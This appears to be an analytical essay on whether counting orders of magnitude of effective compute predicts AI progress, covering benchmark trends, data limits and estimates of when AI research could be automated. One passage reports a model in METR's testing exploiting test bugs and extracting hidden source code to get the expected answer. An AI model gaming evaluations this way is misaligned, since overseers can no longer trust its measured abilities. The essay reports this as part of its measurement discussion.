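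### What a step is worth

Even a perfect forecast of test scores would not show that each order of magnitude adds the same amount of useful ability. Ho and colleagues' combined capability scale makes the difficulty plain. Ho and colleagues found that capability C on that scale is related to METR's time horizon by roughly:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, which by the formula multiplies their time horizon by 7.6 each year. Progress is therefore linear in points and exponential in time horizon. The data fit both descriptions equally well because they describe the same progress in different units. To tell which scale tracks usefulness, you need a measure of value that doesn't come from the test scores.

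Working time is a natural candidate for measuring capability. If an hour of skilled work always costs the same, a model that can do tasks twice as long is twice as useful. Ben West raised this idea in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) but called it an implausible simplification. A month-long project is more than a series of five-minute tasks, and a model that can finish one may be worth far more than in proportion to the hours. It may also be worth less, if someone has to check all of the work.

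Revenue is another candidate. OpenAI has published graphs in which its compute and its revenue both triple each year, as though each extra unit of compute brought in the same amount of money. Ord doubts that the extra compute caused the extra revenue. Revenue depends on prices, competition and how many customers are left to win, and it may determine how much compute OpenAI can buy, rather than the reverse. He doesn't believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

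Aschenbrenner doesn't expect value to grow in equal steps. Situational Awareness predicts a "sonic boom" in which much of the economic value arrives at once, near the end. Models that fall short of a full remote worker take a lot of tedious effort to fit into a company, while a model that can join the staff takes very little. If he is right, the usefulness of past models is a poor guide to the usefulness of the next one. A forecaster has to know how much effective compute a model needs to work as a full remote worker, and counting equal steps in compute doesn't provide that number.

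### Running out of text

So far, the calculations have assumed that developers can always find more data. Kaplan and colleagues found regular improvement only when model size and data grew together, with diminishing returns when either one stayed fixed. The Chinchilla law shows why:

L = L∞ + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. If D stops growing, the last term stops shrinking and becomes a second floor under the loss. More compute can then only make the model larger, and each order of magnitude reduces the loss by less than the one before.

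Aschenbrenner calls this the data wall and takes it seriously. Llama 3 had already trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, holds over 100 trillion tokens, but simple deduplication leaves about 30 trillion. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, but he cites research showing that after 16 passes, the benefit of further repetition quickly falls to nothing.

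The Chinchilla rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6 × N × D operations, so compute under this rule is about 0.3 × D².

| Physical compute | Tokens needed | Passes over 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | 8.4 trillion | 0.3 |
| 1.1 orders of magnitude above GPT-4 | 30 trillion | 1 |
| 2 orders above | 84 trillion | 3 |
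| 3 orders above | 265 trillion | 9 |
| 3.5 orders above | 480 trillion | 16 |

By this count, the largest training runs used up the fresh text in early 2025. Repeating that text could supply enough data for the 2 or 3 orders of magnitude of physical compute that Aschenbrenner expects by the end of 2027, although each later pass would improve the model less. The table is only a guide. Companies also have books, licensed archives and text from their own products, so they would reach the limit later. But they often train smaller models on far more text than the rule prescribes, because small models are cheaper to run, and this makes them reach the limit sooner.

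Aschenbrenner responds that models should be able to learn more from the same text. A model skims a mathematics textbook once, whereas a student stops to think, tries the exercises and talks to friends. He expects synthetic data, which models write themselves, and reinforcement learning to give models something like this practice. He cites the precedent of AlphaGo, which first imitated human games of Go and then became better than any human by playing millions of games against itself. He admits "a very real chance things stall out", but thinks a solution could make models much better than plain scaling would have.

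Two years later, developers rely heavily on both substitutes, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and models have kept improving quickly, so the stall has not happened. It is much less clear how much an order of magnitude more of either one improves a model. Nobody has published a scaling law for either that covers as wide a range as those for pretraining, and the companies keep most of their results private.

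Reinforcement learning usually gives a model feedback once per long answer, while pretraining gives it feedback on every token. Ord estimates that a model can therefore take in only a thousandth to a millionth as much information per hour of reinforcement learning as per hour of pretraining. *How well does RL scale?* (Ord, 2025) argues that most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning, which users then have to pay for with every question. Ord thinks the improvement for answers of a fixed length is too small to drive progress.

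The information estimate isn't conclusive, because a single verdict on a hard proof may teach a model more of what people want than thousands of tokens of advertising. In February 2026, Ord still saw room for about two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning. In his discussion with Tremlett, he expected only "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and a noticeable one from 2027. He thought added compute would become perhaps half as important to progress as it had been since 2020, even if the scaling laws for error continue to hold. Rapid progress in 2026 is some evidence against his forecast, but his main prediction is about later years.

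His other concern is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer and where companies care enough to build the training tasks. Pretraining on more text, by contrast, made models better at almost everything. If reinforcement learning supplies the next orders of magnitude, a model could gain as much as before on mathematics and programming tests but much less on work that a computer can't score. AI research includes both kinds of work. A computer can check whether a program runs faster or a new method lowers the error, but it can't easily check whether a question was worth studying.

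## What the added compute has bought since GPT-4

OpenAI's next two large releases after GPT-4 did not improve in step with the compute that went into them, though they roughly should have if every order of magnitude brings a comparable gain. The first used far more compute than GPT-4 and disappointed people, and the second did better with less compute than the first.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, with perhaps ten times as much compute as GPT-4 (the lowest estimate is three times). It is the closest thing to a clean test of adding compute, because OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length before answering. Many people found it disappointing, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought it was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and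 saw this as "a big disaster".

Whether GPT-4.5 fell short depends on the comparison. In the September 2026 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126.2 and GPT-4.5 at 137.6, which puts GPT-4.5 two points above the trend line for leading models without long reasoning. Its 11-point gain over GPT-4 is about half the 21-point gain from InstructGPT to GPT-4, which came with 1.8 orders of magnitude more compute. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, both steps gained about 12 points per order of magnitude, as the constancy assumption predicts.

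People who expected another GPT-4-sized jump were therefore expecting too much from a tenfold increase in compute. They were also comparing GPT-4.5 with the models available in early 2025, and it scored below several reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 (142.7) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8), which had come out three days before GPT-4.5.

Compute can't explain all of the 11-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, because methods and data also improved in the two years between them. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nicknamed 3.6, had already reached 134.3. DeepSeek-V3 reached 137.1 a month after GPT-4.5's release, with a small fraction of GPT-4.5's compute. If OpenAI's methods were as good as its competitors', the extra compute may have added only a few points.

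GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored 150. Epoch AI attributes the result to cheap gains from post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. If pretraining costs $200 million and post-training costs $2 million, tripling pretraining adds $400 million, while tripling post-training adds $4 million. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new techniques let developers match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining.

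OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and training tasks. OpenAI was short of time, because Anthropic was ahead in programming and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. It was also short of chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them.

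The table compares several models with GPT-4. The compute estimates are in orders of magnitude and are rough.

| Model | Release | Training compute above GPT-4 | ECI | Points above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.3 | 128.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 137.6 | 11.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | under 0.5 | 147.1 | 20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.9 | 143.0 | 16.8 |
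| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1.4 | 146.9 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | 150.0 | 23.8 |

OpenAI's o3 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on InstructGPT, with less than a third as many added orders of magnitude of compute. Grok 4 did no better than o3, although xAI used at least eight times as much compute. In 2025, training compute was therefore a poor guide to how capable different companies' models were.

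### Testing for an acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether overall progress had sped up, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

For each measure, Epoch AI tried eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The others included a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several smooth upward curves. A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better even if the underlying trend hasn't changed, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured how well the curve predicted later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly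 by their average error over the following six months.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of lines predicted best across the three, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well, so we can't tell from the test whether progress has settled at a faster rate or is still speeding up. This makes a large difference to a forecast that runs to the end of 2027.

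WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. Still, the three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

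According to Epoch AI's September update, the leading ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Starting the earlier trend at GPT-4 exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it makes that trend look flat at first. GPT-4 was unusually good for its time and led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI. Claude 3 Opus, which overtook it, scored only 0.3 points higher.

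An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data from before GPT-4, found a smaller speed-up of 90 percent. It dated the change to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. If that date is right, reasoning models can't fully explain the speed-up, though such dates are imprecise.

METR's time horizons have accelerated more sharply. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates are equivalent to multiplying by 3.6, 7 and 17 each year. These estimates also depend on the choice of tasks, since METR's older task set gives doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

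The measurements are also getting less reliable as models improve. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same software. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts to cheat.

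In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

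### More ability per order of magnitude

The leading ECI score has risen faster since reasoning models arrived, but growth in training compute has not sped up. Epoch AI's long-run trend has stayed at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year since 2020, and the largest runs have grown by about 0.55 orders of magnitude a year since GPT-4. If compute grew at 0.55 a year, the leading ECI score rose by 11 points per order of magnitude of training compute before reasoning models and has risen by 25 since. If it grew at 0.7 a year, the score rose by 9 points per order of magnitude before reasoning models and has risen by 20 since.

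Some of the difference comes from compute that the estimates leave out. If post-training compute grew from almost nothing to match pretraining between late 2024 and mid-2026, total compute would have doubled. That adds about 0.17 orders of magnitude a year and lowers the recent figure from 25 points to about 19, still well above 11. Reasoning models also use much more compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

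Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, nevertheless argue that compute sets the pace. They found that between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons of its models grew at nearly the same rate. Their explanation starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is the compute multiplier, C is training compute and X is the compute a company uses for experiments. F can be any smooth function, and β and λ are positive constants. In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, better algorithms come from experiments, and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find.

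If X grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast, measured in orders of magnitude. If C and X are also fixed shares of total research compute, then:

growth of Y = c × growth of research compute

Both sides have grown steadily, so c must be constant, which requires F to be a power law. This is Aschenbrenner's third premise, with performance measured by the logarithm of the time horizon. It also implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

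To test this, Whitfill and colleagues looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which the developers varied the compute but kept the methods the same. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within families over about four orders of magnitude of compute, and 95 percent after a correction for how well each model's size and amount of training data were balanced. The gains levelled off slightly at the top of that range. They don't consider the test decisive because it covers only two families.

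The formula predicts a delay under OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 percent success rate seven years later than the simple trend implies.

The Llama and Qwen test is better evidence than the matching growth rates, since any two quantities that grow exponentially will look proportional. The formula fits the recent past poorly. OpenAI's total capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while METR's time horizons grew 17-fold a year. That makes c about 2, compared with about 1 for the whole period. If reasoning models brought a one-off gain, c may fall back to 1, and a compute slowdown would then delay progress as much as the forecast implies. The formula would underestimate progress if AI systems did so much of the research that compute for experiments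 was no longer a limit, which the model assumes won't happen.

### The Mythos jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, the gain between the two models was about six months' worth of progress.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI trends, went through the possible causes that spring. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four:

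- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its competitors.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not keep repeating.
- Models were learning general skills for long tasks, so gains on such tasks would keep accelerating.
- AI was making Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could work three times as fast.

Todd found the first two most plausible. Mythos cost users about five times as much, which suggests the model was about five times as large. Outside estimates also suggest a larger model, putting its training compute at about seven times that of Claude Opus 4, from a year earlier. Todd thought the models available before Mythos hadn't sped up researchers enough to explain the jump.

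Epoch AI's data support the idea that Anthropic was catching up. Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 points below the trend line for leading reasoning models in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 was 2 points below it in February. An outside conversion of Anthropic's figures put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, when the line was at 159.6. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 162.5, half a point above the line. From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.5 points while the line rose by 7.7, so about two fifths of the gain was catching up.

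Competitors were also close behind Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 about two weeks after the announcement. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks, the area where Anthropic had raised the most alarm.

Models released since Mythos have stayed close to the old trend line, which suggests that Mythos did not start a faster trend for the whole field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released by October, and the line reaches 166 in late September. The ECI may miss an acceleration in the long programming tasks that Anthropic's index probably emphasises, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's inquiry at Anthropic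 found capabilities have lately advanced about twice as fast as before. Still, a larger training run and catching up seem enough to explain the jump on the ECI, which is the broader index.

### How the forecasts have fared

By October 2026, most forecasters had underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

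| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
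| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers' median) | Solution announced in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two rows were higher than most people's. Events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme when it came out in 2025.

Forecasters did better over shorter periods. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The median was too low by about 13 points for simple computer-use tasks and by 20 points for a cybersecurity benchmark. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made her predictions for 2026 on January 14. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she already considered those for software engineering much too conservative.

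The scores don't show that counting orders of magnitude works better than extending trends by date. Todd attributes much of his error to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Extending the faster trend by date would have been more accurate and required no estimate of compute. Effective compute is supposed to grow steadily with time, so the two methods usually give similar forecasts, which makes it hard to tell from an accurate forecast which method is better.

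Aschenbrenner expected a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027, but measured by benchmarks, it came early. A rough conversion from time horizons puts the first jump at 32 to 35 ECI points, so a second would end between 158 and 161. GPT-5.4 Pro passed 158 in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro passed 161 in April. Measured by time horizons, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the low estimate for a second jump in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 passed the high estimate in February 2026, with a time horizon of about 14 hours.

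In mathematics, models are far ahead of a smart high-schooler. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Models are not as far ahead in other areas. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 on a mathematics version of the ECI but 164 on a software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. When Epoch AI had models play a complex board game repeatedly, it saw little evidence that they learned from experience.

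### Was the count right?

At Aschenbrenner's rate of one order of magnitude a year, effective compute had grown by only about three orders of magnitude when the second jump in benchmark scores arrived, compared with 4.5 to 6 for the first jump. The second jump therefore came earlier than his count implies.

The more generous reading is that the projection was right, but partly for different reasons. Aschenbrenner left unhobbling out of his totals but expected it to matter about as much as compute or algorithms. He named long thinking as one of its main forms three months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and guessed that it could be worth about three orders of magnitude of pretraining. Adding even half of that to the three orders of magnitude from the trends brings the total within the range for the first jump. On this view, he foresaw the main causes of progress but overestimated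 how much base models would contribute and underestimated post-training and reasoning.

The less generous reading is that effective compute can be made to fit any result. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 added 21 ECI points for 2.4 to 4.1 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or 5 to 9 points per order of magnitude. At that rate, the 40-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra should have taken 4.5 to 7.7 orders of magnitude. Physical compute supplied about 2. If algorithms supplied the rest over three and a half years, their efficiency improved by a factor of 5 to 40 a year.

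That agrees with Ho's best guess of 10 times a year, but the agreement is weak confirmation. If models had gained only 20 points, the same calculation would have given 1.2 to 3.5 times a year, which also agrees with several published estimates. Most of those estimates, and much of Ho's evidence, come from comparing how capable models are with how much compute they used, so they can't independently check whether each order of magnitude brings the same gain.

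The generous reading is fair to Aschenbrenner as a forecaster, because he wrote down the missing causes beforehand, but it is weaker as a defence of the method. A forecaster in 2024 who used only the two trends Aschenbrenner counted would have expected a little over half of the second jump by the spring of 2026. To get the timing right, they would also have needed to know how much reasoning would add, which they could not have worked out from the growth of compute before 2024.

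A proper test would train the same kind of model at several scales up to the frontier, keeping the data and methods, including post-training, fixed. Companies run experiments like this but rarely publish them.

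## Whether a second jump would reach automated researchers

Measured by benchmarks, the second jump was complete by the spring of 2026, yet no AI company has replaced its researchers with AI. A correct forecast of the jump therefore doesn't settle what the jump will bring. Situational Awareness gets from one to the other in three steps:

1. The first jump took models from preschooler to smart high-schooler, so a second will likely take them past PhDs and the best experts in a field.
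2. Unhobbling turns the chatbot into an agent that knows the company, uses a computer and works alone on a project for weeks.
3. An expert with those abilities can do the whole job of an AI researcher.

The first step has the least support. The forecast holds only if, by the end of 2027, effective compute (E) reaches the level at which a model could do the whole job (E*). Everything Aschenbrenner counts concerns E, so it doesn't show how high E* is.

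He hints at E* when he writes that a drop-in remote worker will probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, "but possibly not even that much better". That would put E* within an order of magnitude or two of GPT-4 and make most of the count unnecessary. The school ages suggest about five orders of magnitude, but only because that is the size of the jump. The count is just as compatible with fifteen. Choosing between these numbers takes a separate argument, and forecasters have tried several.

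### A threshold based on the brain

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates that 10³⁶ FLOP would have been enough to train AGI with the methods of 2020, if experts had a few years to experiment with that much compute. AGI here means AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The figure is the median of a wide distribution, which Davidson took from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something comparable to the human brain.

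Davidson's second input is what he calls the effective FLOP gap. It is the extra effective compute needed to get from AI that could readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could perform all of them. His best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The evidence points in several directions:

| Evidence | Gap it suggests (orders of magnitude) |
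|---|---|
| Improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | About 5 |
| Brain size and intelligence in people and animals | About 1 to 2 |
| Training on tasks that last months instead of seconds | More than 5 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise |
| Total requirement, less what 2023 models lacked | At most 9 |

The first estimate is the same kind of guess as Aschenbrenner's. Davidson put the compute difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 at about 300-fold, tried both models, and guessed that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap. The brain estimate starts from data suggesting that a 10 percent bigger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolates that a brain ten times as big would add 120 points, and he calls this extrapolation heroic. A model ten times as large needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the training compute, so the brain estimate comes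 to 1 to 2 orders of magnitude.

Davidson converted the gap into years by multiplying three quantities that grow over time: the quality of algorithms, the computing power a dollar buys, and the money spent on the largest training run. With human effort alone, effective compute grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year in his simplest version, so a gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross. He then let AI do a rising share of the research and of the wider economy's work, which makes all three quantities grow faster. In his simulations, the median time for automation to rise from 20 percent to 100 percent of tasks in software and hardware research is 4.3 years, with an 80 percent range of 1.6 to 14.6.

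Davidson's scale can also show where Aschenbrenner's second jump would end. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At Aschenbrenner's rate of algorithmic progress, two years of improvement make that equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods.

| Point on the scale | Effective compute, 2020 methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10²⁶·³ |
| GPT-4 plus 5 orders of magnitude | 10³¹·³ |
| Davidson: 20 percent of cognitive tasks | 10³² |
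| Second jump plus 3 orders for long thinking | 10³⁴·³ |
| Davidson: all cognitive tasks | 10³⁶ |

By Davidson's central estimates, the second jump would stop a little short of AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks. Getting from there to AGI would take almost another whole jump. Even if Aschenbrenner is right that long thinking is worth about three orders of magnitude, the 2027 model would still be 1.7 orders of magnitude short of AGI. Davidson's thresholds for research are slightly lower than those for the whole economy, but not by enough to change this.

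Even the position of today's models on this scale is uncertain. If algorithms have improved by half an order of magnitude a year since 2020, a late-2026 training run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP is equivalent to 10³⁰·³, well below Davidson's threshold for 20 percent of tasks. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, the same run is equivalent to 10³³·³, well above the threshold.

The weakest assumption is that some amount of compute would be enough. Davidson assumes that better algorithms only reduce the compute needed, and that no essential ability requires a method nobody had in 2020. If research depends on such a method, there is no E* to reach by scaling up. He also doesn't treat data and training tasks as separate inputs, although companies now spend heavily on both.

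His dates now look too late, but for a different reason. His simulations gave a median year for AGI of 2043, partly because he assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency only every 2.5 years, or 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. With the faster growth in compute and algorithms since then, the same framework gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). This update changes the growth rates but not the threshold.

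### A threshold based on imitation

In 2023, Epoch AI built a forecast that uses a scaling law instead of a comparison with the brain. It assumes that a model good enough at prediction can write a scientific paper indistinguishable from an expert's. A perfect judge would get a little evidence from each token about who wrote the text, and the amount depends on how far the model's prediction error is above the lowest possible error. As the error falls, the judge has to read more before deciding. Epoch AI chose the length of text over which the model must fool a reader, calculated the prediction error this allows, and used the Chinchilla scaling law to find the compute needed to reach that error.

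Human readers need more text than a perfect judge would, so the method has to correct for the difference. Epoch AI polled its own staff on how much more they need, and the median was 53 times as much, with a 70 percent range of 10 to 290. The length of text came from another internal poll, with an 80 percent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Epoch AI then shifted the distribution downwards, because imitating experts may be a wasteful way to automate research. It also adjusted the distribution because training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution.

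The result was a 57 percent chance of meeting the compute requirement by 2030 and an 85 percent chance by 2050. Epoch AI warned against reading these figures as its overall view. The poll answers strongly influence them, and the test is a questionable measure of research because a reader may be unable to tell an invented experiment from a real one, even though a company gains nothing from an invented one.

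### A threshold based on time horizon

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that benchmarks now give better evidence about the threshold than comparisons with the brain. Its model begins with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, and gets there as follows:

1. Take METR's time horizons for past models and relate them to effective compute.
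2. Guess how long a time horizon an automated coder would need.
3. Extend the trend to that horizon and read off the effective compute. This is the threshold.
4. Let models below the threshold automate part of the coding, and feed the saved labour back into research, so that effective compute grows faster.

A second stage covers research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends with an AI that matches the best human researcher in research taste and can therefore automate the research completely. This AI is the closest equivalent to Aschenbrenner's automated researcher. In a third stage, such systems improve themselves.

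The guess in step 2 is the weakest part. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, asks whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one month at 80 percent success or one of a hundred years. AI models passed three hours at 80 percent success in April 2026. A month of work is about 6 doublings beyond that, and a hundred years of work is about 16. If horizons double every four months, AI models reach one month in early 2028 and a hundred years in mid-2031. If horizons double every seven months, the dates are late 2029 and 2035.

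The first jump brought seven doublings for 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute. At that rate, the ten doublings between a month and a century would take roughly 7 to 9 orders of magnitude, so the uncertainty about what automated researchers would require is larger than the whole second jump.

The shape of the trend matters about as much. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the AI Futures Project expects each doubling to come more easily than the last. If the doubling time is constant instead, Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder becomes 2034, five years later. If he also assumes the recent doubling time of about four months, the date becomes 2030. These calculations are from December 2025, and the project has since moved its forecasts earlier.

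The project had no equivalent of METR's tasks for research taste, so it estimated how fast taste would improve from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures, such as from the median performer's level to a top performer's. This assumes that taste improves like skills that have tests. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate from repeated measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers, if enough such measurements existed.

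### A threshold based on work already automated

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does without time horizons. Its author, Thomas Kwa, found that the setting for how fast doublings get easier or harder could move the AI Futures Project's automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He cut the 33 parameters to 8 and related effective compute directly to the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

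f = σ((ln E − ln E₅₀) / w)

Here f is the automated share, σ is the S-shaped function used for time horizons, and E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The constant w sets how slowly capability turns into automation. Raising f from 50 to 73 percent takes eʷ times as much effective compute. Kwa puts w between 1.5 and 4.2, so that step takes 4.5 to 67 times as much.

To place the curve, he assumes that AI could do 25 to 50 percent of the tasks in January 2026. The distance from there to 99 percent follows from the formula:

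Shortest: 1.5 × (ln 99 − ln 1) = 6.9, or 3.0 orders of magnitude

Longest: 4.2 × (ln 99 + ln 3) = 23.9, or 10.4 orders of magnitude

Kwa starts with compute growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency growing 5-fold, which together add 1.1 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. If that pace stayed constant, 99 percent automation would arrive between late 2028 and 2035. In his simulations, where automation speeds up research and new ideas get harder to find, the median is 2032.

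An advantage of this approach is that it starts from the work in question instead of from brains or exams. But Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses, and the starting share comes from informally asking people. He also deliberately excludes full automation, so f approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. At 99 percent, people still do 1 percent of the tasks, and METR's formula doesn't distinguish between trivial paperwork and deciding what to study.

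The thresholds also use different definitions of effective compute. Aschenbrenner counts only improvements to base models. Davidson includes all algorithmic progress, and a threshold read from time horizons includes whatever tools and post-training the tested models had. Someone who takes E* from one source and E from another can easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

### This decade or bust

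Aschenbrenner's addendum offers a way to reason without knowing E*. If our uncertainty about AGI is spread over orders of magnitude of effective compute, the probability of reaching it in a given year is:

growth in that year × probability per order of magnitude

Suppose E* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4, so each order of magnitude has a 10 percent chance of containing it. Suppose also that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2030, and by 0.2 a year afterwards. Each year then has a 10 percent chance of bringing AGI through 2030 and a 2 percent chance after that. The cumulative probability reaches 50 percent by the end of 2027 and 80 percent by the end of 2030, with the remaining 20 percent spread over the following ten years.

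The argument depends on this slowdown. Once spending on clusters reaches its limit, it can grow only as fast as GDP, and growth of 2 percent adds less than a hundredth of an order of magnitude a year. Aschenbrenner expects the other sources of growth to weaken too. Chips have improved quickly partly because designers have specialised them for AI and moved to less precise arithmetic, which they can do only once. Algorithmic research has grown by drawing in people and money, but by then most of the available talent will already be in the field. He is least certain that algorithmic progress will slow.

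The numbers depend heavily on the prior, the distribution a forecaster starts with. The table keeps the two growth rates and changes only the prior. The bell curves are normal distributions over orders of magnitude above GPT-4, each given by its centre and standard deviation.

| Prior for E* | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | During 2027, if not before | Median further wait, if not by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
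| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 50% | 80% | 17% | 5 years |
| Uniform from 0 to 20 | 25% | 40% | 6% | 30 years |
| Bell curve, centre 5, deviation 1.5 | 50% | 98% | 33% | 2 years |
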